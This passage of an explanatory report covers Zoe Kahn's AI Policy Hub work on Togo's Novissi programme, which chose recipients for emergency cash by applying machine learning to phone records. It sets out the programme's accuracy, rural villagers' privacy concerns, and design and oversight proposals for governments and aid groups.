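# Zoe Kahn's AI Policy Hub work on involving affected communities in algorithmic decisions

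## The fellowship and the cash programme behind it

Zoe Kahn studies what happens to people when institutions use algorithms to make decisions about them, mostly by talking to those people. In the 2022–23 academic year, as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley's School of Information, she was one of six fellows in the first cohort of the university's AI Policy Hub, which trained graduate students to turn research on artificial intelligence into proposals for policymakers. That same year she interviewed villagers in Togo, in West Africa. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government had applied machine learning (software that finds patterns in known cases and applies them to new ones) to phone records to decide who in the countryside would get emergency cash. The programme was called Novissi, which means "solidarity" in the Ewé language.

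Her work is part of a wider debate about participatory algorithm design, the idea that the public, or the people an algorithm will sort, should help decide whether it is built, for what purpose and how. Novissi is a hard case for that debate. The government was acting in an emergency, and the system identified poor people more accurately than most of the methods available at the time, so the reasons for stopping to consult villagers were not obvious.

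### The fellowship

Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and CITRIS, a University of California technology institute, launched the Hub in spring 2022, and the first fellows started that autumn. According to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort*, they were to research a specialised topic in AI and develop policy recommendations on it. CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* acknowledges funding for the 2022 launch from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. It is unclear how much of that money reached Kahn's cohort. The only grant with a published amount, $600,000 in Future of Life Institute's *University of California at Berkeley* (2023), is dated 19 October 2023, after her fellowship year.

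The public description of her project is brief. The UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *2022 Annual Report* gives it one line, on the "unanticipated dynamics" AI systems can set off, some of them harmful, and does not mention Togo. But the same phrase links the project to Novissi, Togo's cash programme, because she gave a guest talk at Stanford in November 2022 and again in April 2023 called "Exploring Assumptions and Unanticipated Dynamics in the Design of Novissi". She had already given a talk with that title in April 2022, before the fellowship began, so the Hub seems to have taken on a project that was under way. On 20 April 2023 she and the other five fellows presented at the Hub's first research symposium. CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub hosts inaugural research symposium* names the speakers but gives no titles for the fellows' talks.

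Kahn's CV lists the fellowship but no policy brief from it. Her recommendations to governments and aid organisations have to come from other work, chiefly an essay on her method and papers from 2024 and 2025. None of those papers is a fellowship publication, but the fieldwork behind them overlapped with the fellowship. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (Kahn, Pere and colleagues, 2024) reports visits to Togolese villages from December 2022 to April 2023, after pilot interviews by phone in 2021.

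Kahn's two research advisors were Jenna Burrell, with whom she had written about internet-enabled work in rural regions, and Joshua Blumenstock, who had helped build the system she was asking villagers about.

### How Novissi chose whom to pay

In aid programmes, targeting means deciding who is eligible when there is not enough for everyone. Wealthy countries mostly use income records to do this. Togo had no such records for most of its people, and it had no social registry, a list of each household's living conditions that many countries use instead. Its last census, from 2011, contained no information on household wealth (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022, *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*).

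When the government launched Novissi on 8 April 2020, it therefore fell back on the voter registry, in which people had stated their home and occupation. The programme paid informal workers, such as vendors, hairdressers and taxi drivers, in and around the capital, Lomé. Women got about $22.50 a month and men about $20, for three months, through mobile money, a service that holds and transfers cash by phone. This quickly got money to people whom the lockdown had stopped from working, but it was badly suited to finding the poorest Togolese, since extreme poverty is worst in the countryside.

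The nonprofit GiveDirectly paid for the rural expansion, which began in late 2020, and academic researchers designed another procedure for it. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers* (January 2021) is the team's plain-language account of the procedure.

To find the poorest places, the team first took wealth estimates for every 2.4-by-2.4-kilometre square of land. These came from a model from other work, trained on household surveys and satellite images, in which metal roofs and good roads tend to indicate wealth. The team then calculated a population-weighted average for each of Togo's 397 cantons, the smallest administrative units, and the government decided to cover the 100 poorest. The canton averages were only a rough guide, with a correlation of 0.57 with the consumption households had reported in a national survey,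 where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Choosing people within those cantons required a second model, trained on examples of people whose poverty was already known. In September 2020 surveyors phoned roughly 10,000 subscribers and asked about their households and belongings; 8,915 of these interviews went into the published analysis. Economists prefer to measure poverty in countries like Togo by recording everything a household eats and buys, but this was not feasible over the phone. The researchers instead used a proxy means test, a formula that estimates consumption from a dozen simpler facts about a household. Their formula captured about 48 per cent of the variation in actual consumption. For the rural programme, the team trained the model to predict this estimate, which the plain-language summary simplifies slightly to consumption itself.

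With the respondents' consent, the team matched each survey to that person's mobile phone metadata, obtained from Togo's two operators. Metadata are records of phone use that exclude the content of calls and messages. A call record includes both numbers, the time, the duration and the cell tower, and a mobile money record includes the parties, the time and the amount. The researchers used these records to compute about 900 to 1,000 measures per subscriber, such as the number of contacts, the calls made abroad and the average mobile money balance, and trained the model to predict poverty from them. Its predictions correlated at 0.41 with the proxy means test. The correlation was still 0.35 using only measures of where in the country a person made calls, which suggests that much of the model's predictive power came from geography.

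The team then ran the model on the records of all 5.7 million mobile subscribers in Togo. About 57,000 people in the 100 cantons, roughly one resident in ten, became eligible because their estimated consumption was below $1.25 a day. The researchers handed over only a list of eligible subscribers, so neither the government nor GiveDirectly saw the phone records or the scores.

For a villager, the process began only at this point. She dialled a short code on any basic phone, either her own or a borrowed one with her SIM card in it. *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (Debenedetti, 2021) reproduces the registration screens, where she entered her voter ID number, a security code from the same card and her surname, then agreed to share personal information with the programme. If she was on the list and her voter ID came from an eligible canton, the money arrived at once. Otherwise, she received a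 text message saying she was not eligible at that time.

The order of these steps matters for any argument about consent, because only the survey respondents agreed to the use of their phone records beforehand. If anyone else dialled in, they saw the consent screen after the researchers had already scored them.

### How many people, and how many cantons

Novissi used an algorithm and phone records to choose only a minority of the people it paid. By March 2021 the government had paid 819,972 people, most of them under the earlier rules based on occupation and place. Debenedetti puts the number paid through the GiveDirectly partnership, which used the phone records, at 138,531 by July 2021, about a sixth as many. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*, a summary by a network of poverty researchers, also reports the two figures separately.

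Sources disagree on the number of cantons. Aiken and colleagues and the January 2021 account give 100, while Debenedetti, writing in July 2021, and Kahn and her co-authors give 200. The most likely explanation is that the programme opened in 100 cantons and later grew to 200, which would fit the rise in recipients from about 57,000 to 138,531. This is an inference from dates and counts, and it does not quite fit Debenedetti's wording, which ties the figure of 200 to the partnership of October 2020. The accuracy figures are for the 100-canton design.

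### How well it found the poor

An exclusion error is a person whom a programme was meant to reach but left out. The rural budget could cover 29 per cent of registrants, so Aiken and colleagues, in a paper in *Nature*, asked what share of the poorest 29 per cent each selection method would have missed. They did this for the actual rural programme, using the phone survey, and for a hypothetical nationwide one, using in-person interviews from 2018–19 that had measured consumption properly.

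| Method of choosing recipients | Poor people missed, rural Novissi | Poor people missed, simulated nationwide programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's first rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
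| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Short poverty questionnaire | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | no data | 37% |

The paper's best-known result, that phone data cut exclusion errors by 4 to 21 per cent, comes from comparing the first row with the two below it, which show the geographic options the government was considering. These cuts are relative. The largest, about a fifth, is the fall from 67 to 53 per cent, and the smallest is the fall from 52 to 50 per cent in the nationwide simulation. For the programme Togo actually ran, the range was about 13 to 21 per cent.

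The methods in the last three rows need a full social registry. Phone-based selection did worse than these methods, with 9 to 35 per cent more exclusion errors. The comparison is hypothetical, since Togo had no registry. It also overstates the accuracy of the proxy means test, because the researchers fitted and tested it on the same survey, and in real use such formulas become less accurate over time. Phone models do too. With a model and phone records about 18 months old, precision (the share of recipients who really are poor) fell by 10 to 14 per cent, nearly enough to cancel the advantage over geographic selection.

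A fair reading is that the method improved on what Togo could otherwise have done that autumn but still missed more than half of the people it was meant to reach. That figure understates how many people the programme as a whole missed, because the survey covered only people with active phones. In the 2018–19 interviews, 71 per cent of rural men and 33 per cent of rural women owned a phone. Only about 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 per cent of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. More than a quarter of registrations came from numbers with no usable phone history and so no score, probably in part because people had bought new SIM cards to apply. These hurdles overlap, so multiplying the rates together would exaggerate the loss. But even among the poorest survey respondents who had a voter ID and completed registration, the model passed over about four in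 ten.

The researchers also checked whether the errors affected some groups more than others. They found no systematic disadvantage for women or for particular ethnic, religious or age groups, though accuracy differed slightly between groups. The audit used data on heads of household with phones, so it doesn't show how the errors affected rural women without phones.

All of this is the builders' assessment of their own system. Blumenstock was on the team that designed the method and is an author of the *Nature* paper. He and Emily Aiken, that paper's first author, co-wrote the privacy study with Kahn, who had commented on the team's January 2021 write-up. The research on what villagers thought therefore came from inside the same group, which gave Kahn access few outsiders would have had but also meant that her co-authors had a stake in the results. These ties don't make the numbers suspect,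 and the *Nature* paper reports its exclusions openly.

The group had consulted villagers before Kahn went. Ahead of the rural launch, GiveDirectly and members of the research team held focus groups and interviews with likely recipients, and the team contacted more than 100 village and community leaders. It also planned a large in-person survey for early 2021, but postponed it indefinitely when COVID-19 cases rose again. In *Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data*, Aiken (2024) lists acceptability to the communities concerned as one of the criteria for judging such a system, along with accuracy, cost and speed. The *Nature* evaluation has no figures on acceptability. It can measure whether refusing an applicant was correct, but not what the applicant thought of the refusal, or what a neighbour who got the money thought of a government that chose people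 by their phone records.

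## What villagers in Togo said about phone data

Kahn and colleagues interviewed 124 people in rural Togo between January 2021 and April 2023, and asked 32 of them about privacy. Those 32 worried mostly about what a spouse or neighbour might learn from their phone data. Few minded the government having the data, although that is the concern privacy scholars write about most.

Kahn wrote the study with Meyebinesso Farida Carelle Pere, an independent researcher from Togo, and with Aiken, Nitin Kohli and Blumenstock at Berkeley. The counts come from the 2024 preprint. Kahn writes in *News* that the study was accepted in October 2024 for CSCW 2025, a conference on how people use computers together. The final version appeared in *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*.

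Kahn and her coauthors call the villagers experiential experts, a term from Young, Magassa and Friedman (2019) for people who know a matter from living it or from being close to someone who does. Domain experts are people with professional or scholarly knowledge, such as privacy researchers and data scientists. They have raised several worries about phone metadata: someone could re-identify supposedly anonymous records, subscribers rarely consent, many poorer countries have no privacy law covering such data, and a state could use it to watch people. Linnet Taylor, who studies data and development, warned in 2016 of "function creep", where data gathered for a good purpose ends up serving a repressive one, such as tracking dissidents.

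### Finding questions people could answer

The team needed three attempts to get useful answers. From January to May 2021 they phoned 16 people, who could talk at length about Novissi but struggled with the questions on privacy. The interviewers asked how they would feel if the government, an aid organisation or foreign researchers saw where they made calls or how much mobile money they had. Some thought the records included what they had said on the phone, and others were confused about how precisely the records showed their location, so their opinions were partly about data that didn't exist.

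The researchers therefore made laminated picture cards for the four kinds of data they wanted to discuss: mobile money, calls, text messages and location. Pere helped choose images that villagers would recognise, such as the map of Togo that schools use, and basic phones instead of smartphones. In December 2022 the team took the cards to two villages and interviewed 20 people. With the cards, people now understood what an operator records. But when the interviewers asked how people would and would not like others to use this information, many said they could not imagine any use for it, good or bad.

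Kahn and her co-authors concluded that they had been asking villagers to do the domain experts' job. The main round took place in three villages over seven weeks, from February to April 2023. They began with everyday life, asking villagers what they would not want others to know, who shouldn't know it, and why. Then they brought out the cards. Finally, they read aloud four short stories about things a government might do with phone data, so that villagers didn't have to come up with uses themselves. Pere had told the team that oral storytelling was still common in the villages.

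All 32 people in the privacy interviews answered the opening questions, but only 15 went on to the cards, and only 13 of those heard the stories. According to the authors, many people had stopped work to talk and could not stay long, and answers to the later, narrower questions soon became repetitive, which is when qualitative researchers usually stop.

The team chose three contrasting villages. In one, 37 per cent of eligible voters had registered for Novissi, and in another fewer than 1 per cent had. The third was in a canton where every registered voter qualified for a single payment in July 2020 because of travel restrictions during a COVID-19 outbreak, so its recipients had not been selected using phone data. Of the 32 people, 15 had received Novissi money, 13 had registered without receiving any and four had not registered. Nineteen were farmers, and none had gone beyond middle school.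 The privacy questions did not mention Novissi, though a few people brought it up themselves, so the answers are about phone data in general rather than the programme.

### What people hide, and from whom

Money was the most common secret, so the paper focuses on finances. People also mentioned infidelity, infertility, theft and witchcraft.

| What people raised | Opening questions, 32 people | Phone metadata, 15 people |
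|---|---|---|
| Shame | 14 | 4 |
| Jealousy | 9 | 6 |
| Loss of control over their own money | 6 | 11 |
| Less concern about distant bodies, such as the government, than about people nearby | 7 | 11 |

Villagers felt ashamed of hard times. Abide, a 38-year-old woman (all names are pseudonyms), had once been unable to feed her family for three days and had told only her brother-in-law. She feared that her relatives would tell her to leave her husband. Good times brought jealousy, which many villagers linked to witchcraft. Mawuena, 35, said that if he were building a house, he would finish it before telling his in-laws, in case envious people ruined the plan.

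Control over money was mainly an issue between husbands and wives. Meyebinebè, 42, said that if she told her husband about a profit of 1,500 CFA francs, he would ask for 1,000 and cooking would use up the rest. Men also feared that their wives would take money they knew about. Tchilabalo, 36, described a neighbour who had saved to repay a loan and then beat his wife in an argument. She left the following night with the money, which Tchilabalo took as proof that women should not know what men have.

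This is relational privacy, meaning control over what people close by learn about you, and it applied to phone data too. Mobile money balances and payments seemed the most sensitive records. The rise in the third row, from 6 of 32 to 11 of 15, makes sense, since a spouse could demand or take the money. Calls and travel mattered mostly as signs of money, since a woman who phoned a lot or travelled around the country was probably doing well in business. Soumbalo, 38, wanted to hide his mobile money payments from his wife because they would expose an affair. He wasn't worried about call records, since they would not show her what he had talked about.

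Experts have written a lot about the harm that location and contact records can do. When interviewers asked about these records, villagers generally did not find them sensitive unless they could see how someone might misuse them. The cards explained what an operator records, but not what an analyst can work out from it, such as a person's politics from the places they visit. Few villagers are likely to have learned this elsewhere. Paradigm Initiative (2021), a digital rights group, described digital rights as a new idea in Togo and reported a huge lack of knowledge among citizens. So the lack of concern about location is weak evidence that villagers would accept such tracking if they knew what it could reveal.

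Four of the 15 people were pleased to learn of the records, because these records could settle an argument over whether somebody had sent money.

Other research supports the finding about people nearby. *Misstrauen und soziale Hierarchien als blinde Flecken in ICT4D-Projekten* (Keja and Knodel, 2019) draws on about 200 in-depth interviews held in mostly urban parts of Togo between 2015 and 2018. People kept their travel plans to themselves for fear of arousing jealousy and then having bad luck on the road, and many said that phones broke up couples. Phone sharing raises related problems in neighboring Ghana, where *No, I Can't Be a Security Personnel on Your Phone*, by Tweneboah, Munyendo and Zou, examines security and privacy threats from shared infrastructure in rural areas.

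### The four stories

The stories formed two pairs. In one story, the government wants to give money to the poorest people and uses phone data to find them, reasoning that someone who has a lot of mobile money or often travels to Lomé is probably better off. In the other story in the pair, the government finds the poorest people the same way and forces them to work.

The other pair of stories was about religion. People who neither make nor answer calls during Muslim prayer times or church services are probably observant. In the helpful version, the government uses this information to avoid phoning people about new programmes while they are worshipping. In the harmful version, it punishes people who do not practise. The interviewers read the stories in random order and asked people how they felt about each use and why.

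The two stories in each pair involve the same data and inference, so any difference in the answers has to come from the purpose. All 13 listeners accepted both helpful uses and rejected both harmful ones. Naka, 30, called the forced-labour story a kind of slavery coming back to Togo. The listeners' acceptance of the aid story is more informative than their predictable rejection of forced labour, because anyone who objected to all government use of phone data should have objected to the aid story too.

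But the stories did not test the worry about function creep. Each one gave the government a single fixed intention, so the listeners approved of aid that did not lead to other uses of the data. Taylor worries that the first story could turn into the second, with officials drawing up a list of poor households for an aid programme and a later government using it for something else. The team did not tell that story or ask how likely people thought any of the four were.

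Ten of the 13 also doubted that phone data would show the truth. Soka, a 40-year-old woman, pointed out that the money in a person's account may belong to someone else. Suppose a widow with 1,000 CFA francs of her own keeps another 40,000, roughly $65, for a brother who has no SIM card. The operator records a balance of 41,000 under her name and cannot tell whose money it is, and her brother does not appear in the data. A model that associates high balances with wealth will raise its estimate of her consumption, which may push her over the limit for aid and make her an exclusion error.

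Novissi's model used the balance alongside hundreds of other measures, so one misleading balance would not necessarily have decided a case. The listeners were reacting to a much cruder rule that used only two. Still, their concern about accuracy was reasonable, because the real model missed about half of the poor people it was supposed to find. When the interviewers asked whether anything else bothered them, they said no.

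### Distance from the state

Abide did not mind the government knowing about the three days without food, because officials were not in the village to gossip about her and might send help. Soumbalo was happy for the government to see his payments because "they can't envy me." The paper describes this physical and social distance as a kind of privacy protection. Domain experts usually see distance as the problem, since it gives power to people villagers cannot reach.

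This is the study's most striking claim and the one that needs the most care. Only seven of the 32 people made the point during the opening questions. The researchers counted themes that people raised without prompting, so silence from the other 25 does not mean that they disagreed. However, the interviewers did ask whether people would mind the government having the same information, and villagers volunteered only the reason for their answer. The 11 of 15 who made the point when discussing phone data are stronger evidence, though 15 people are too few to support a percentage. Even if they had been a random sample, which they were not, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 45 to 92 per cent.

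A more serious difficulty is that villagers often believed, at least at first, that the researchers belonged to Novissi, even though the team had introduced the research as a study to improve future cash programmes and said that taking part would not affect anyone's aid. A poor farmer who thinks the visitors may influence her next payment has good reason to describe the government as a helper and to say she doesn't mind it knowing how poor she is. Kahn and her co-authors accept that this belief may explain why people talked so much about poverty and saw the government as a source of money, but they don't think it changes their overall conclusions. They are probably right about the fears of spouses and neighbours, since nobody would expect to gain aid by describing a theft or an affair. It is harder to tell how much the hope of money shaped what people said about the government.

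The setting may have had a similar effect. Village development committees, which handle local administration, helped recruit participants, and many interviews took place in public. The researchers worked with the committees because they needed local permission, and asked them for a range of people. Participants chose where to talk, and Pere advised that a private meeting could look secretive. The team also offered everyone an off-the-record conversation, so that a person could seem to take part without doing so, but nobody accepted.

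People in these interviews admitted to hunger, debt and adultery, so they were willing to discuss embarrassing things in that setting. But criticising the government carries a different risk, and Keja and Knodel found that Togolese people looked over their shoulders and lowered their voices when politics came up. Kahn's team did not ask about political affiliation, so it is impossible to tell whether the people who were calm about the state were mostly its supporters.

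Aiken and Blumenstock also had a stake in Novissi's targeting, so a finding that villagers do not mind the government using phone data is convenient for them. The paper's safeguards mainly help ensure accurate interpretation. The team spent two to five hours preparing each interpreter, for example to say that an operator "recorded" data rather than "knew" it, because "knew" might suggest that a person read through the records. Local speakers spot-checked the translations, and the village committees received the draft in French and discussed it with the researchers by phone. These steps make it unlikely that the paper misreports what people said, but they are less able to catch what people chose not to say, particularly because the reviewers in each village came from the same committees that had helped with recruitment.

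Evidence from elsewhere in Togo doesn't fit the claim about distance well. The people Keja and Knodel interviewed assumed that the state could easily tap their phones, and they often equated the largest operators with the government. Many of them lived in towns, and the sample leaned towards younger men. Part of the fieldwork coincided with the unrest of 2017, when several people went to jail after security forces found "evidence" in their photos or WhatsApp images. The project was also about holding authorities to account, so it presented the state rather differently than a study about cash would.

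A national survey points the same way. In the 2020–21 data from Afrobarometer (2023), an African polling network, 668 of 1,200 Togolese respondents preferred a right to communicate in private and 514 thought the government should be able to monitor private communications (unweighted counts). The Gabonese questionnaire for the same round (Afrobarometer, 2022) mentions mobile phones and gives preventing violence as the reason for monitoring. But the question is about listening to what people say, and several villagers in Kahn's study also thought the content of a call was far more sensitive than the record that it took place. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to.

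General trust in the state is also low. Afrobarometer had earlier found that only 37 per cent of Togolese trusted the president. But people can go along with a government they distrust, as Adaba found during the pandemic (*Manque de confiance, corruption et COVID-19*, 2021). Some of what the villagers told Kahn's team may have reflected this kind of acceptance.

### What villagers could have known about surveillance

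Phone surveillance in Togo was well documented before the main fieldwork. *Nothing Sacred* (2020), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identified a Catholic bishop, a priest and two opposition politicians as targets of spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group in April and May 2019. The spyware, usually called Pegasus, gives its operator access to everything on a phone, including the microphone. NSO says it sells only to governments. Citizen Lab had suspected since 2018 that a Togolese agency ran a Pegasus operation that seemed to spy only in Togo. Some of the operation's websites had Christian or Muslim themes. But CyberScoop noted that Citizen Lab did not explicitly blame the government for the 2019 attacks.

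In July 2021 an international investigation revealed a list of phone numbers that Pegasus clients had allegedly selected, including those of three Togolese journalists, according to *‘Permanent fear’* (2022) from the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). More evidence came out after Kahn's interviews, in January 2024, when Reporters Without Borders announced that it had found Pegasus on the phones of two other Togolese journalists, which Amnesty International confirmed, according to CPJ's *Pegasus spyware used to target Togolese journalists Loïc Lawson and Anani Sossou* (2024). VOA's *Two Togolese Journalists Were Targeted by Pegasus Spyware, Media Advocates Say* reported that one of the phones had at least 23 intrusions between 1 February and 10 July 2021. Kahn's team was phoning villagers during some of those months. Reporters Without Borders also said that the Togolese government was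 an NSO client at the time, according to OCCRP's *RSF Finds Pegasus Spyware in Phones of Togolese Journalists* (2024).

The spyware cases did not involve the operators' records that Novissi used, and the known targets were clergy, politicians and journalists. A farmer who thought the state had no interest in her phone may well have been right. But the cases show that the domain experts' worry was realistic in Togo. Villagers could have had some sense of the risk without following spyware research, because the authorities had cut mobile and internet service during protests and elections, including a nine-day internet shutdown in September 2017.

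Only one person in the study, Djidula, 60, talked about surveillance the way a privacy scholar might. He said that a person with a phone "has nowhere to hide", and compared the phone's hold over people to a father's control of his child. In the old days, he said, a man could bury his money and nobody would find it until he died, but now "they" knew whatever he did in the village. Others may have thought the same without saying so openly, since local officials helped arrange the interviews, which often took place in public.

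Kahn and her co-authors argue that villagers and scholars each notice harms that the other group misses. They compare this with location-tracking apps in the United States, where security experts worried about companies and the state while women worried about violent partners. This argument is stronger than the claim about distance because it does not depend on villagers being right about their government. A text message about aid that arrives on a shared phone can expose someone to her husband even if no official ever misuses her data, and a rule against official misuse would not prevent that.

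## What Kahn recommends to governments and aid organisations

Kahn was looking for ways to warn programme designers about problems like these two years before her fellowship. In autumn 2020, as Novissi expanded into the countryside, the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American organisation that funds social research, awarded her and Blumenstock a grant. Her CV lists the amount as $7,000. The grant was part of a round of quick grants on technology and COVID-19 that the MacArthur and Ford Foundations supported, according to the SSRC's *Announcing the Recipients of the Just Tech Covid-19 Rapid-Response Grants*. The SSRC names both as principal investigators.

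### Social impact scenarios

The grant paid for work on social impact scenarios, which are stories of four to seven paragraphs about how a particular system could help or harm people in a particular place. The SSRC published an essay on the method. The essay is undated, but it cites a paper from October 2021 and the working-paper version of the Novissi study instead of the 2022 article in *Nature*, so it probably appeared around the end of 2021, before Kahn joined the AI Policy Hub.

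The essay starts with the complaint that the people who build data systems for governments are often cut off from the people those systems affect. These builders can then rely on assumptions that villagers would question. Novissi's designers, for example, assumed that each person had their own phone, although sharing phones is common in rural Togo.

To write a scenario, researchers first interview a few people from the affected community and turn their worries into a story. They explore the same themes in further interviews, then give the story to engineers and officials, who are meant to use it to question their own design. For Togo, the team based the first scenario on five pilot interviews lasting one to three hours each, then interviewed 15 more people. The four stories that Kahn's team read aloud to villagers in 2023 were not scenarios of this kind, because they presented the experts'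 concerns to the villagers.

One woman in the pilot interviews said that people in her community often pool money in a single mobile money account to pay for a sick neighbour's treatment. She said that if the government judged her need by her balance, she might hesitate to contribute, or refuse, because she could lose the aid.

An accuracy audit could easily miss this, because the model might score everybody correctly even if people had stopped helping each other. The person who lost out would be a sick neighbour who may never have applied. But this is one woman's guess about what she might do, and it could only happen once people knew that balances counted. It gives a designer something to check, but it isn't evidence that Novissi reduced giving.

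The essay describes the team as developing and evaluating scenarios but reports only what villagers said. Neither it nor Kahn's two later papers on Togo give results from showing a scenario to an official or an engineer. The team was also exploring a similar approach in a San Francisco Bay Area county that was using data to allocate housing and services to homeless people. A government that adopted the method would be adding a small step that might well catch mistakes, but there is no evidence yet that it changes decisions.

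### Who should hold the records

Kahn and colleagues made more direct proposals in their 2024 preprint on privacy, using two design cases. In each, they show how a design that would satisfy privacy scholars could hurt villagers, then do the reverse.

The first case is about who controls the data. Some specialists want communities to own their data through trusts, unions or cooperatives, so that companies and states cannot use it as they please. In a Togolese village, this might mean handing everyone's phone records to an elder. Officials could no longer search the records for the government's opponents, but the elder lives among the people in them. If a married man sent money to a woman in the next village, the elder, unlike an analyst in Lomé, might recognise both names and guess at an affair.

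The opposite design gives the records only to the government or to companies. This addresses the villagers' main fears, because their neighbours learn nothing. But it is close to the current arrangement, and it gives subscribers no say over the data and no protection if the state finds a new use for it.

Kahn and her co-authors suggest storing the data locally, under rules about who in the community may see it and for what purposes. They also suggest sunset clauses, which end the collection, storage, analysis and sharing of data after a set time, so that powerful outsiders have less to misuse later. They don't say who would enforce the local rules. Anyone in the village with the authority to enforce them would also be a neighbour of people in the data, so the original problem could return unless opening the records required more than one person.

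### Aid on a shared phone

In the second case, aid targeting, designers who listened only to privacy scholars might add random noise to the data (differential privacy) or blur the records until each person looks like several others (k-anonymity). They might also ask for consent. None of this hides the outcome from the family, because a programme that pays someone by phone has to send the money to that phone. If designers listened only to villagers, they might focus on discreet messages and reducing the stigma of aid, but leave the government free to keep the records.

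The paper recommends limiting who can use phone records, for what purposes and for how long, and using screens that do not reveal who receives aid. It also suggests using pictures so that people who have trouble reading can register without help.

In an invented household, a woman, her husband and his elderly mother share one phone, with a SIM card in the woman's name. Under the limits on the operator's records, only the targeting team could open them, only to choose recipients for this programme, and it would have to delete them when the programme ended. A later government could not use them to find out whom the family had been calling. But the husband could still find out about his wife's application by picking up the phone after she has applied. He would learn from a payment notice that there is money to ask for, or from a refusal that she had applied.

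The paper doesn't design the discreet screen, but a simple version might send a neutral message and show the result only after the woman enters a PIN. That would hide the result from a husband who glances at the phone, but not from one who demands the PIN.

The suggestion about pictures would be hard to carry out because villagers registered for Novissi through text menus on basic phones, which cannot show pictures. A programme would need printed guides or recorded voices instead. Without them, a woman who cannot read has to show somebody the screen. Tweneboah and colleagues found that people in rural Ghana lock their screens and apps before handing a phone to a helper, but keep quiet about their worries for fear of losing the help.

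Sharing also makes it unclear who is being assessed. The operator's records combine the calls and money of all three people, and the model turns them into one score under the woman's name. The essay on scenarios describes pairs in which a younger person supplied the SIM card and an elder supplied the voter ID. Both assumed the money was for the elder because they thought eligibility depended on the ID. But the model scored SIM cards, so the programme had probably assessed the younger person's phone use and then paid someone else. The younger person could not have registered without a voter ID, but the example shows that the score may have little to do with the person who gets the money.

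*Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (Aiken, Thakur and Blumenstock, 2021) notes that a whole household or small community in rural Africa sometimes relies on one main phone. Deleting records or hiding messages does not make a shared phone's score more accurate.

### Design, oversight and contestation

Kahn's proposals are most specific about design. A government could commission a social impact scenario now, because the essay sets out the scenario's length, sources and readers. The discreet screen at least has a clear purpose, which a programme could test by checking whether relatives can tell who was paid.

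The recommendations on oversight are less detailed. Kahn and her co-authors propose "comprehensive sunset clauses" that would limit access and purpose as well as time, but they suggest no specific time limit, regulator or penalty. In the aid case, these limits apply to the underlying phone records, but Togo's government received only a list of eligible subscribers. An official could use that list to find poor people long after the researchers had deleted every call record, so a sunset clause would need to cover the list too.

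The privacy paper includes no procedure for contestation, meaning an applicant's power to challenge a decision and have it corrected, but its interviews provide a good reason for one. Most of the people who heard the four stories doubted that phone data would show the truth, often for reasons that only the phone's owner could explain, such as looking after someone else's money. It seems to follow that applicants should be able to give that explanation to someone who can change the result, though Kahn and her co-authors do not draw this inference from the interviews.

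An appeals process would have to fit their other findings. If a village committee heard the cases, a woman would have to discuss her finances in front of the people she most wants to hide them from, so a phone line or an outside reviewer would be safer. The reviewer would need evidence beyond the phone records. If the programme deleted its data before the deadline for appeals, nobody could check how it had reached the decision.

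### What GiveDirectly took up

GiveDirectly, the nonprofit that paid for Novissi's rural expansion, consulted Kahn when it wrote rules for its own use of AI. In *GiveDirectly’s approach to responsible AI/ML*, Lummis, Luk and Ramprasad (2024) name her as one of the scholars whose advice informed the rules, but they don't say which parts came from her. The rules also drew on existing standards and interviews with 50 aid recipients in Malawi and Kenya.

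The framework, published in July 2024, commits GiveDirectly to consulting communities before it uses phone records to choose recipients, using data only for its intended purpose, and offering other ways to qualify where feasible. People can contact field staff or a call centre to find out how GiveDirectly uses their data or to have it deleted. The framework overlaps with the privacy paper and is firmer on consent, but it sets no fixed date for deleting data. Communities are consulted on how best to use and explain the method, but they aren't given the power to refuse.

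A right to ask about data is also not the same as a right to appeal. In Bangladesh, GiveDirectly kept a staffed call centre open throughout a later AI-targeted programme to "answer questions and resolve issues", which may or may not have included disputes over eligibility.

Kahn's most practical contribution was helping GiveDirectly explain phone-based targeting. In October 2024 she spent three days in Malawi with its local staff, testing explanations on recipients. On the first day they used facts and pictures adapted from her cards in Togo, but the facts alone still confused people. On the second day they added examples set in local life, which helped a lot. On the third day they dropped the pictures, since a remote emergency programme cannot always use them, and tested a spoken mixture of facts and examples.

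The resulting script compares John, who buys small amounts of airtime and rarely uses his phone, with Mary, who often calls people outside the city, and explains that the programme might judge John poorer. It then asks permission to look at the past six months of phone data, and says that anyone who refuses or has no phone can still qualify through a household visit. This improves on Novissi, which asked most applicants for permission only after scoring them.

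The evidence that the script works is informal. GiveDirectly's account, published in January 2025, includes no comprehension scores, and the team changed the explanation from day to day instead of comparing versions under the same conditions. GiveDirectly also acknowledges that some people will still not understand the script, and that explaining the system in too much detail could make fraud easier.

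The same account offers some support for the findings from Togo. Most recipients GiveDirectly interviewed in February 2024 worried more about family and neighbours seeing their data than about it reaching other organisations, such as the government. Almost all were happy for GiveDirectly to have it, though the organisation recognises they may have said so because they wanted to take part in its programmes. Some did not trust certain government bodies in the same way, which suggests that recipients do not accept an institution having their data just because it is distant from them.

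In May 2024 Kahn presented the Togo research at the Center for Effective Global Action, a Berkeley research centre. Blumenstock was its faculty co-director, according to his biography on the SSRC's grant page. In July Kahn spoke at a White House session on participatory algorithm design and gave a talk to the Deployment Safety Board at Microsoft, where she was an intern that summer, on what Togo might mean for generative AI. Her CV lists the talks but doesn't record any decisions that followed from them. In December she received a further $20,000 from the centre, in partnership with GiveDirectly.

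### From phone records to generative AI

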